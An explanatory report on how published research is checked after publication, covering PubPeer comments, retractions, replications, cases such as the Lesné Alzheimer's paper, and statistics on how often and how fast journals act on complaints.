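# Checking AI-produced research after publication: comments, replications, retractions and their automation

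## How research is checked after it is published

Post-publication scrutiny is any check of a research paper after it is published. Readers post comments, other teams repeat the study, editors look into complaints, and more recently software scans papers for known kinds of fault. It follows peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists to read a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewers usually see the manuscript but little of the work behind it, so they miss some faults, and whether anyone finds these later depends a good deal on who happens to look. Sleuths, who search published papers for faults, do much of this checking. They are usually unpaid and work outside the journals.

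The visible result of a successful check is an editorial notice, a journal's public statement about a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, recognises several kinds of notice, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives short criteria for each. A correction fixes a small error that leaves the conclusions intact. An expression of concern warns readers of a serious and credible doubt that the editor cannot yet settle. A retraction tells readers to stop relying on the findings. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says retracted papers should stay public under a clear label.

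### One paper, from publication to retraction

In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper on Alzheimer's disease by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and six co-authors. They reported that a protein assembly called amyloid beta star 56 built up in the brains of specially bred mice as their memory declined, and that rats injected with it also lost memory. Much of the evidence consisted of western blots, images in which the size and thickness of dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. Other papers cited the work nearly 2,500 times.

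Researchers had doubts early but mostly kept them private. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many researchers said they had tried and failed to repeat the finding, and that most of them never published the failure. In 2008, Dennis Selkoe, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, did publish his failure to find the protein in human brain extracts or spinal fluid, but the *Nature* paper remained unchanged.

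A reader's comment was the step that mattered. Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, found complaints about Lesné's figures on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, while looking into an unrelated drug company. In one blot he saw straight-edged discolorations around the bands, which suggested that someone had cut and pasted them, and other bands looked like duplicates, according to Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota researcher seeks to sustain Alzheimer's findings amid image scandal*. Schrag flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers, posted his concerns on PubPeer, and took them to the US National Institutes of Health in January 2022. He also wrote to the journals.

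*Nature* began an inquiry and in July 2022 attached a note to the paper telling readers to use its results with caution. The University of Minnesota, where Lesné and Ashe worked, had started its own investigation in June. Ashe eventually replied on PubPeer, accepting that several figures "have been manipulated" but writing that she had not known and maintaining that the conclusions still held. She wanted to publish a correction backed by newer experiments. She told Olson (2024), in *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease*, that the editors declined, so she chose to retract.

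*Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images* (*Science*, 2024) reported that the university told *Nature* it had reviewed two of the images and closed that review with no finding of misconduct, but that its statement left out several other questioned figures in the same paper. Elisabeth Bik, an image specialist who had checked Schrag's findings, asked how manipulating figures could not be misconduct. She argued that independent bodies should handle such cases because a university has money and reputation at stake.

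The retraction came on 24 June 2024, more than eighteen years after publication and 29 months after Schrag's report. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites signs of "excessive manipulation" in the figures and data that nobody could verify from the records. Six authors agreed to the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one did not answer the editors. Lesné announced his resignation in February 2025, after the university alerted journals to concerns about four of his papers, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025).

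Other journals with suspect papers by Lesné had been waiting for the university to finish its inquiry. COPE has advised against this since August 2025, when it issued the guidance described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Under that guidance, an editor who is convinced that a paper is seriously flawed should retract it as soon as possible, even if the institution has not reached a verdict or the authors are not cooperating. If the inquiry will take several months, the editor should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. COPE set no deadline, and Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, called the advice on timing too vague. An expression of concern can also be permanent, because some doubts are never resolved.

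### Where comments and retractions are recorded

PubPeer accepts comments on any paper with a standard identifier. Commenters can stay anonymous, but they must argue from publicly verifiable information and may not allege misconduct. The site automatically alerts a paper's authors, who have a permanent right of reply. According to PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, moderators check that a comment is factual and polite but not whether it is right, and many disputes would need the original data, which are usually unavailable. Moderators usually reject comments based on the output of automatic image-analysis tools because, in their experience, people almost never interpret that output correctly. Comments can be minor or even favourable, so the number of PubPeer comments doesn't show how many papers are faulty.

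The Retraction Watch Database is a catalogue of editorial notices built by the Center for Scientific Integrity, which also runs the news site Retraction Watch. Crossref (2023), which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the data in September 2023 and opened them to the public. Each entry gives one or more reasons for the notice. According to Retraction Watch's *Building The Database* (2023), the compilers check the journal's wording against misconduct findings and press reports where those exist.

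Many more of a researcher's papers may be flagged than retracted. Sleuths have flagged 44 studies connected with one researcher who works on the development of the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. A university investigation has so far led to four retractions, according to The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026). Publishers sometimes retract papers in bulk, typically when they suspect a paper mill, a business that produces and sells fake or worthless papers. The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid such suspicions, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Yearly retraction totals therefore include both single cases that took years and batches that a publisher handled together.

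### Reproduction, robustness check and replication

Schrag worked from the published images, but most other checks repeat some part of the study, and it matters which part. A climate paper that *Nature* published in April 2024 is a useful example. In it, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used about four decades of economic records from some 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect growth, and projected that the world's economic output would fall 62% by 2100.

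A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers, here the 62%. A robustness check analyses the same data in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion still holds. Outside researchers did this with the climate paper and found that Uzbekistan's records for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell to 23%, according to *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025) in the *Wall Street Journal*. A replication tests the same claim on newly collected data, which in this case could mean growth records from years or regions that the original did not cover. Writers use these words loosely. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a system that performs reproductions,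 despite its title.

The climate researchers took the criticism well. They posted a revised analysis in August 2025, when the critiques appeared, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. They retracted the study in December and plan to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). A retraction therefore doesn't by itself mean that researchers were dishonest. In its earlier guidelines, COPE (2020) told editors to consider retracting unreliable findings whether they came from major error or fabrication.

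### Honest error, weak method and fabrication

Which check can expose a fault depends on the kind of fault. An honest error is a slip in carrying out a plan. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 finding that growth drops sharply once public debt passes 90% of national income rested partly on a spreadsheet mistake, which a graduate student's team found when they reworked the numbers. Reproduction is the natural test for such errors, but rerunning the original file repeats the mistake. Someone has to read the file closely, or rebuild the analysis from the paper's description and see where the results differ.

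A study can be carried out correctly and still have a weak method, because its sample is too small or its result depends on one questionable choice. Robustness checks expose dependence on a single choice, while replications are better at exposing the problems of a small sample. Real papers often combine errors with weak methods. Kubota and colleagues point out that Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out available observations and weighted countries in an unusual way, which more careful spreadsheet work would not have fixed.

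Fabrication, the invention of data, is harder to detect because invented data can go through flawless code and give the same answer every time. Some forensic tests detect figures that could not be real. For example, if ten people each answer in whole numbers, their average cannot be 3.47, and a tool called GRIM checks for such impossibilities. Other software searches for duplicated images. But Kubota and colleagues note that such tools cannot verify that anyone collected the data as described. A failed replication casts doubt on the claim without showing why it failed, and the Alzheimer's case suggests that such failures are easily overlooked.

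Researchers can also check a paper against the sources it cites. In December 2026 the *American Economic Review* retracted a 2019 paper by Michela Giorcelli on a management training programme in postwar Italy. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, had searched the archives cited in the paper and found no evidence for its account of the programme's size or geography. Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s. A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten images contained text from the digital era, according to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction, and her university will not comment while it evaluates the matter.

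The economist Monasterio (2026) argues in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli* that AI could not have caught the problem in this case, because the code and data might be open and reproducible without raising any alarm, and it took a reader who knew the archives. This is one economist's untested judgement, but it is persuasive for re-analysis of the data. The revealing images were also not public until Cantoni's comment prompted their release.

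### When checks amount to oversight

Individual successes like these do not yet make an oversight layer. That phrase fits only if people who rely on research can count on the checks: someone other than the authors examines a known share of papers, finds faults at a known rate, and gets the public record changed before too much rests on the claim. A simple model keeps these requirements apart:

share of faulty papers publicly corrected = c × d × a

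Here c is coverage, the share of faulty papers that a person or program examines after publication. The share of those examined papers in which the checker finds the fault is d, a form of recall (the share of real errors that a checker finds). The share of found faults that lead to an editorial notice is a.

In a hypothetical case, readers examine 10% of faulty papers and find the fault in 70% of those, and journals act on 20% of the faults found. Out of 1,000 faulty papers, readers would examine 100 and find the fault in 70, and journals would issue notices for 14, or 1.4% (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.20). If software examined every paper and found faults at the same rate as those readers, the figure would rise to 14%. If it found every fault, the figure would still be only 20%, unless journals acted on a larger share of the findings.

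Records of comments, retractions and replication projects supply real values for these terms, but they need to be used with care. Sleuths choose papers that already look suspicious, so coverage of faulty papers may be higher than coverage of papers in general. The model also leaves out false alarms. A checker's precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. If precision is low, editors spend their time on unfounded complaints, which will tend to lower *a*.

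The time between a paper's publication and the public notice of its fault needs to be measured separately, because the formula counts each corrected paper the same regardless of the delay. The delay was under twenty months for the climate paper, nearly eight years for the Italian one and eighteen years for the Alzheimer's one.

### What "AI-produced" means

AI can contribute to a paper to different degrees. In an AI-polished paper, people did the study and a language model tidied the wording. In an AI-written paper, a model drafted much of the text, regardless of who did the analysis or, as can happen with paper mills, whether any was done. In AI-conducted research, an AI system did much of the analysis or reasoning, though a person may have written the whole report. Only this last kind is AI-produced research in the sense that matters for oversight. A detector of chatbot phrasing can flag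 a sound human study polished with AI and miss a faulty AI analysis written up by a person. COPE's 2025 guidance lists "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the grounds for retraction, which could cover any of the three.

Researchers seldom checked published work even before AI. Kubota and colleagues point out that everyone benefits when somebody verifies a result, but the person who does it gives up time for work that is hard to publish and can damage a career. They worry that claims will now accumulate faster than researchers can evaluate them. AI reduces the work of producing papers, but it may not reduce the work of checking them as quickly.

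## What records of public comments on papers show

PubPeer is the main source of evidence for estimating how many papers anyone examines and how often journals act once somebody has pointed out a fault. By November 2026 it held more than half a million comments from fourteen years of operation, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026).

### How much of the literature gets a comment

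Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023), in *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science*, counted 101,272 papers with at least one comment between 2012 and the end of 2021. A large part of that total came from comments produced by software. In 2016 one account posted automatic checks in bulk, mostly of the statistics in psychology papers. In *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (2023), the same team excluded 47,633 papers whose only comments were these automatic checks, which left 51,882.

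OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, listed 156.7 million publications at the time, so people had commented on about one in 3,000 on PubPeer. That understates the attention a typical new paper gets, because the catalogue includes papers published long before PubPeer existed. But the shares were small even for publishers that commenters watch closely: 1.4% of papers from Cell Press, 0.6% from the Public Library of Science, and 0.1% from the publisher of *Science*. The highest share Maddi and colleagues list is 6.4%, for the medical publisher Verduci Editore.

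The share of papers with comments understates coverage, because readers who check a paper carefully and find nothing wrong usually post nothing. Nobody knows by how much. One way around this is to search a whole field for faults and then count how many of them readers had already reported. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports such a search of animal research on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. There were image problems in 243 articles. Nobody had previously flagged 231 of them (95.1%), although some had been in print for over a decade. Earlier readers had therefore reported about 5% of the articles in which the search revealed problems. This is close to a direct measurement of coverage times recall, though only for one small field and one kind of fault.

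Commenters concentrate on biology and medicine. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, found that 57% of the papers that commenters accused of error or misconduct were in the life sciences and 20% were in the health sciences. Only 3% were in the social sciences and humanities, though about 30% of journals belong to those fields. A likely reason is that anyone with the published file can see a duplicated image, while a mistake in a statistical analysis often can't be found without the data. Prestige also seems to matter, since the most-cited quarter of journals published 79% of the accused papers but only about 44% of all articles. People who fabricate results may aim for famous journals, or famous journals may have more readers, and the comment records can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

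When Maddi and colleagues compared papers within the same field, open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, were 16% less common on PubPeer than expected. Without that adjustment, open-access journals are 33% more common on PubPeer than in the catalogue, but biology and medicine publish more openly than most fields. Maddi and colleagues suggest that commenters may be able to read other papers through pirate libraries such as Sci-Hub, and that open-access papers may have fewer faults. Their retraction data fit poorly with the second suggestion, because among papers with comments, journals retracted open-access ones somewhat more often, even after the team allowed for field.

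### How often journals act on a complaint

Ortega and Delgado-Quirós collected PubPeer discussions in 2019 and 2020, removed automated posts, and sorted 17,244 articles by keywords in the comments. They checked the keyword method by classifying 4,000 comments by hand, and found a precision of 88.1%. They judged that 14,290 of the articles deserved an editorial notice, because commenters had alleged manipulation, publishing fraud (mainly plagiarism and fake peer review), a flawed method or an honest error. They then searched PubPeer, the Retraction Watch Database and PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, and found that journals had issued notices for 21.5% of those articles.

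| Complaint | Articles | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data or images | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Publishing fraud | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Flawed method | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Honest error | 408 | 21.1% |

Whether a paper received a notice depended more on the journal than on the kind of complaint. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* issued notices for 38.2% of its papers that drew complaints, and *Oncotarget* for 13.0%. Notices were also often milder than the complaints. When commenters alleged manipulation, journals published corrections about as often as retractions. Some of the corrected papers may have contained innocent mix-ups, but Ortega and Delgado-Quirós also raise the possibility that authors replaced a bad image to save the rest of the paper. In the haemorrhage study, nine of 55 articles still had image problems after correction.

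The 21.5% figure may be too low, partly because journals are slow. In this sample, a correction came 296 days after the comment and a retraction 541 days after. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós fitted a straight line to the trend in earlier years and estimated that journals would eventually issue notices for 34.1% of the accused papers published in 2019, but nobody has yet checked this projection against a count. Some of the 14,290 complaints must also have been wrong, which would mean that journals acted on a larger share of the real faults.

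Researchers disagree about how many complaints deserve a notice. Wager and Veitch, in *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, read every PubPeer comment up to the end of 2016 on research articles in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They found 177 comments on 99 articles, but only nine articles had comments about fraud or error that might call for action by the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós reviewed the same classification and counted 31 articles, mostly because they included 20 with complaints about method. The journals had issued five notices, which is more than half of nine but only 16% of 31.

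Wager and Veitch have a point about clinical research, where a complaint about method is often a disagreement between competent people. Their point matters much less for the 21.5% figure, because only 8% of the papers in that calculation drew complaints about method, while 77% involved alleged manipulation.

Wager and Veitch also asked the editors whether they had seen the comments, and none had. The journals issued their five notices after learning of the problems in other ways. So a notice that follows a comment may not have been prompted by it.

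### How many retractions had a comment first

For *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop started instead from 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers had retracted, withdrawn or removed between 2021 and 2025. She read the PubPeer comments on each one, because many people comment only to record that a retraction has happened. She had expected 10% to 20% of the papers to have a comment from before the retraction, but found one on 58%.

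The share is lower for retractions in general. PubPeer figures published by Retraction Watch show that 20,784 papers received a comment before they were retracted, a median of ten months beforehand. The Retraction Watch Database lists 59,843 retractions since PubPeer opened, so about 35% had an earlier comment. Bishop's sample was bound to give a higher figure because highly cited papers have more readers, and because her citation threshold excludes most of the paper-mill articles that publishers retract in batches.

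Bishop's 58% is the share of annulled papers that had a comment, while Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's 21.5% is the share of papers with a serious complaint that got a notice. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that comments work better than Ortega and Delgado-Quirós suggest. Both calculations leave out faulty papers that had no comment and no notice, and there could be any number of them.

The percentages in the two studies don't show what share of faulty papers journals deal with. Suppose readers rightly complain about 1,000 papers, and journals issue notices for 215 of them and for another 156 faulty papers that nobody had commented on. Journals have then acted on 21.5% of complaints, and 58% of the 371 papers with notices had an earlier comment, as in the two studies. Those 371 papers are 7.4% of all faulty papers if the literature contains 5,000, but 0.4% if it contains 100,000.

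The haemorrhage study helps fill this gap for papers with bad images. If readers report about 5% of these papers, and journals act on between 21.5% and 34% of reports, journals publicly correct between 1% and 2% of them. The inputs come from different sets of papers, so this is only a rough estimate.

### Does it help to complain in public?

None of these figures shows that comments cause retractions. The best evidence on whether they do comes from an unplanned comparison created when a blog closed. In the second half of 2012, Paul Brookes, a researcher at the University of Rochester Medical Center, anonymously ran Science-Fraud.org. Readers sent him suspected data problems, mostly in western blots, and he checked them with forensic software before posting. When legal threats forced him to close the site in January 2013, he had posted complaints about 274 papers and had unposted complaints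 about another 223. His correspondents had also sent their complaints to the journals and universities, so editors should have heard about both groups of papers, but only the complaints about the first group had been made public.

Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, found that by December 2013 journals had retracted 16 of the public papers and two of the private ones. They had corrected 47 public papers and five private ones. The public papers were therefore 6.5 times as likely to be retracted and 7.7 times as likely to be corrected. Overall, journals had acted on 23% of the public papers and 3.1% of the private ones.

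This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts cases into groups. The sorting was not random, though, and several differences between the groups favour the public papers:

- Journals had less time to act on the private complaints, which reached Brookes between November 2012 and January 2013. The earliest public ones dated from July 2012.
- The private papers were nearly three years older on average. The US Office of Research Integrity has a six-year limit on investigating allegations, so there may have been less pressure to correct them.
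- The blog was still running when the first of the private complaints arrived. Brookes may have posted the clearest cases first and left weaker ones waiting. Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014) also noted that the later allegations may have had less support.
- Brookes could not confirm that every journal had actually received the complaint.

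The sample is also effectively smaller than 497, because several papers often came from the same laboratory, and a journal or university that acts on one of them is more likely to act on the rest. In the public group, 28 of 75 laboratories (37%) had at least one paper retracted or corrected, compared with six of 62 (10%) in the private group. The public group's rate was about four times as high.

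Brookes withheld the list of papers for fear of a libel claim, so nobody else can check the result. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch who reviewed the manuscript, was reluctant to judge it without the data. Another reviewer, whose report PeerJ published with the article, wrote that there was no way to tell whether uncontrolled factors differed between the groups. These are fair objections. Age and timing probably can't explain all of such a large gap, but the true effect of publicity could easily be much smaller than sevenfold.

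Brookes offers a plausible reason for the effect. An editor who receives a private email about one figure sees a single problem, but an editor who can also read about six other papers from the same laboratory sees a pattern that is harder to put down to carelessness. Among laboratories with at least one retraction or correction, journals acted on 62% of the flagged papers in the public group and 27% in the private group.

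### Who does the checking

A few people do much of this work. In Bishop's sample, the ten most prolific commenters with stable names or pseudonyms had made the first comment on 27% of all 800 annulled papers, which is nearly half of those with any earlier comment. These figures may understate the concentration, because some people use a new pseudonym for every post. If a few of the most prolific commenters stopped, many faults in prominent papers would probably go unreported for longer.

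People who report problems in papers have many reasons to give up. *Is biomedical research self-correcting?* reports that journals are often reluctant to engage with good-faith criticism, or even hostile to it. Brookes once wrote to a journal about problems in five papers, then sent 15 follow-up emails to the journal, its board members and the society that oversees it, and got no answer. Many journals have a policy of ignoring anonymous complaints, partly to stop researchers from sabotaging their rivals. When The Scientist asked a handful of journals whether they monitored sites like PubPeer, only some said they did.

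A journal may respond to a reporter when it has not responded to a public comment. A PubPeer commenter pointed out that two papers by the editor-in-chief of *Biology of Sport* cited works that do not exist. After a reporter inquired, the journal said it would correct the papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*.

Sleuths who publish their concerns because a publisher hasn't responded can also face legal action. In October 2022 Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Lausanne, told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) about suspicious citations in conference proceedings it had published. He heard nothing, so in January 2023 he wrote a blog post about them. The chair of most of the conferences sued him, and in June 2025 a Swiss court convicted Pirelli of defamation.

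Four months later the ACM finished its investigation, which led it to retract 38 papers. An appeals court then overturned Pirelli's conviction and ordered the plaintiff to pay about 27,000 Swiss francs in costs, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*. The court relied on the ACM's findings to conclude that he had told the truth. He might still have a conviction without those findings, and he would have had them as evidence at his first trial if the ACM had reached them three years earlier.

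Given these risks, many commenters understandably stay anonymous. PubMed's own comment service, PubMed Commons, accepted only signed comments from people with papers in the index. It closed in 2018 for lack of interest, according to the blog Science Surf. Brookes describes reporting fabricated data to an editor who would act only if Brookes gave his name. He refused because the paper's lead author sat on a panel that reviewed his grant applications.

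Anonymity also protects careless and malicious accusers. One of the PeerJ reviewers, who otherwise supported Brookes's conclusions, worried that a baseless allegation can damage a paper's reputation and leave its authors trying to prove a negative. *The PubPeer conundrum* (2024) argues that universities and US government agencies treat every PubPeer comment about data integrity as a possible misconduct allegation. It says the volume of comments has overwhelmed institutions and threatens to draw resources away from other work on research integrity.

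Bishop disagrees that PubPeer is a place for smears. She examined comments on papers from UK universities over a two-year period, and all 345 met the site's rules on what a comment may contain. This is good evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence that the commenters were right, because PubPeer's moderators enforce those rules and readers never see the comments they reject. Bishop also found cases where an author or another commenter had convincingly rebutted a criticism.

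She also argues that the many retractions that follow comments suggest sleuths are often right, since publishers are reluctant to retract. A retraction takes work, may embarrass the journal and can lead to a lawsuit. Her argument is reasonable for retracted papers, but it gives little evidence about the roughly four in five accused papers for which Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found no notice. Journals and universities often investigate in private and publish nothing when they find no wrongdoing, as Brookes points out, so an outsider can't tell whether an editor rejected a complaint or nobody read it.

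Bishop estimates that one employee could check a publisher's new PubPeer comments in about 40 minutes a day, and PubPeer provides a dashboard for this. Investigating the serious complaints would take far longer.

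## What retraction records show

Retraction records include retractions that began with a private email, a university inquiry or a publisher's own audit, which comment records omit. They are therefore a better guide to how many papers journals retract and how long that takes.

### The rate and its growth

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 million journal and conference papers published between 1992 and 2021. Publishers had retracted about 31,000 of them by October 2025, including 0.12% of those published in 2021, or about one in 830.

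The team assigned each retraction to the year the paper came out, so a 2021 paper that a journal retracted in 2023 counts towards 2021. This gives the risk of retraction for papers from a given year. Dividing a year's retractions by the same year's papers, as many people do, compares two different sets of papers, because many of the notices concern older work.

Retraction counts for recent years are always incomplete. In the last decade the median delay between publication and retraction was about two years, so a count of 2024 papers would miss many retractions that are still to come. Venturini and colleagues stopped at 2021 for this reason, which gave even the newest papers nearly four years to be retracted. They accept that journals may retract more papers from 2018 to 2021, so 0.12% is best read as a minimum.

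To measure growth, they compared three descriptions of the trend: a constant risk, a risk that rises by the same amount each year, and a risk that rises by the same percentage each year. The constant percentage fitted best:

risk in year t = i₀ × e^(g(t − t₀))

Here i₀ is the risk in the starting year t₀, and g is the growth rate. The risk doubles every ln 2 / g years, estimated at 5.6 years, which means it grows about 13% a year. This is the risk per paper, so its growth comes on top of the growth in the number of papers. Retractions seem to have accelerated for papers from 2019 to 2021, and Venturini and colleagues warn that a short-lived shock may have affected their estimate.

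The retraction rate has grown more slowly in some parts of science. For biomedical papers led by researchers at European institutions, it rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2000 to almost 45 per 100,000 in 2020, according to The Publication Plan's *Why are retraction rates rising?* (2024). That is a doubling about every ten years.

The median delay between publication and retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for recent ones. Venturini and colleagues take this as a sign of faster detection, but part of the fall comes from how the delay is measured. Journals have had 33 years to retract a 1992 paper and only four to retract one from 2021, so the median for recent papers doesn't yet include the slowest retractions. A fairer comparison would count only retractions within four years of publication for both old and new papers.

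### Why the totals differ

*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also reports 0.12%, but as the average for nearly 42 million papers published from 2000 to 2024 in journals indexed by Web of Science, a selective commercial catalogue. Its figure for papers published in 2022 alone is 0.43%. Venturini and colleagues' 0.12% is for a single year, when the rate had risen close to its highest, and their average over the whole period is only about 0.03%. The two studies also cover different periods and use different catalogues. OpenAlex, which Venturini and colleagues used, lists many more papers, including ones from journals that few sleuths read.

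Oransky gives a third figure in WPR's *More published research should be debunked and retracted, watchdogs say*, where he says that retractions amount to between one in 1,000 and one in 500 of the papers published each year, or 0.1% to 0.2%. This rate compares a year's retractions with a year's output, so it depends heavily on which papers one counts. Ten thousand retractions are 0.2% of five million papers but 0.36% of the 2.8 million that Web of Science listed for 2021, so all of these figures can be right.

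The number of retractions differs between databases too, for several reasons:

- The Retraction Watch Database includes other notices. For the ten publishers in Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, it had 49,268 entries, of which 46,087 were retractions. The rest were expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements, in which a publisher reverses a retraction.
- Zhou and colleagues used a database that takes English-language notices from journal websites and leaves out conference abstracts. Conference items make up 98% of the retractions by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has retracted more than 10,000 papers.
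- Compilers need time to enter notices. In April 2026 Retraction Watch expected its total for 2025 to rise as its staff finished entering that year's retractions by hand.

Counts of retractions in 2023, the record year, range from just over 10,000 to more than 14,000. So a small difference between two studies, or a dip in the latest year, is weak evidence that journals have changed their behavior.

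Retraction rates also vary widely between fields, so the overall average can be a poor guide to the risk in a particular topic. Zhou and colleagues found about 3.5 retractions per 10,000 papers in physics and 34 in electrical engineering and computer science. In one narrow topic, AI-enhanced learning, journals have retracted about 35% of papers, nearly 300 times the overall average rate.

### How long each publisher takes

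Oppenlaender compared retractions by ten publishers from 1997 to early 2026. The median delay ranged from 41 days to more than four years.

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 |
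| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 |
| Public Library of Science | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 |

The medians in this table are a poor guide to which publishers are most vigilant, because each paper counts separately toward the median even when a publisher handles hundreds in a single decision. ACM made 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference proceedings, so its median of 189 days mostly reflects how long that one decision took. Similarly, if a publisher removes 900 conference papers after two months and takes five years over each of 100 other cases, its median delay is two months, even though the 900 papers may have needed only one investigation.

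The calculation also leaves out faulty papers that a publisher never retracts. A publisher that goes back and retracts bad ten-year-old papers will therefore have a longer median delay than if it had ignored them. This may partly explain the Public Library of Science's long delay. It retracts at a higher rate than most of the others, often for problems with data or duplicated images, which can take long to find and investigate.

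Oppenlaender views IEEE more favourably, presenting its record as proof that a publisher can retract on a large scale without long delays. The record does show that fast removal is possible. But 9,526 of IEEE's retractions carry a label for notices with little or no information, so outsiders usually can't tell what was wrong with the paper or how anyone noticed. That makes it hard to credit IEEE with good detection.

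Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, tried to remove the effect of batches. They kept 15,461 papers, published from 2012 to 2021, that journals had retracted individually, and found an average delay of 918 days, or about two and a half years. A reader who reports a single bad paper should probably expect a delay closer to this. However, the filter excluded only notices that covered two or more papers, so a batch in which every paper had its own notice would have stayed in.

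Zheng and colleagues also studied publicity, matching papers that had at least nine news mentions before retraction with unmentioned papers of similar field, age, journal standing and author standing. Journals retracted the heavily covered papers sooner. They also retracted papers with many mentions on X sooner, but the difference for blogs was not statistically significant. News coverage may put pressure on editors, as Brookes's comparison suggested. But blatant faults may both attract reporters and be easier for editors to confirm, and matching on field and journal can't rule this out. Fewer than one in 20 of the retracted papers in the study had any news coverage before retraction.

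### How bulk retractions work

In an ordinary retraction case, an editor examines one paper and decides whether its findings still stand. In a bulk case, the publisher discovers that a group of papers passed through the same corrupted process, then retracts them together or works through them one by one. The corrupted process is often peer review, which paper mills can subvert by supplying false reviewers or bribing editors. Investigators don't need to find a scientific error in each paper.

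The largest example is the publisher Hindawi. After buying it, Wiley retracted about 11,000 Hindawi papers, which caused most of the record total for 2023. Oppenlaender found that 90% of Hindawi's retractions cite third-party involvement and 77% cite concerns about peer review. Hindawi has retracted 3.2% of everything it has published since 1997. This one clean-up produced more retractions than Elsevier has made since 1997, although Elsevier published over 40 times as many papers.

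Retractions can take years. The latest 119 at the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* came in October 2026, five years after the journal began investigating. It had seen a jump in submissions and in requests to change the author list after submission, which can be a sign that someone is selling authorship. Web of Science put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it in May 2025. In July 2025, Retraction Watch reported, the publisher stopped taking new submissions to concentrate on the investigation and said it had marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation.

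The publisher put notices on those articles after an outside team led by René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist, analysed the journal's papers. More than a quarter of the articles in one sample from the journal contained inappropriately duplicated images, according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. The notices warned readers more than a year before the October retractions. For a reader deciding whether to rely on a paper, the date of the first public warning matters more than the date of the final decision.

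Bulk retraction is the only part of the current system that deals with faulty papers by the thousand. This is possible because the papers share something suspicious, such as a reviewer, an editor or a template. An isolated mistake in an honest study has no such link to other papers, so a large number of bulk retractions is little evidence of how well journals find ordinary errors.

### How many papers deserve retraction

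A commonly quoted estimate is that 2% of papers deserve to be retracted. If that is right, Venturini and colleagues' retraction rate for 2021 implies that journals eventually retract about 6% of those papers. Retraction Watch has popularised the 2% estimate, which comes from at least two quite different sources.

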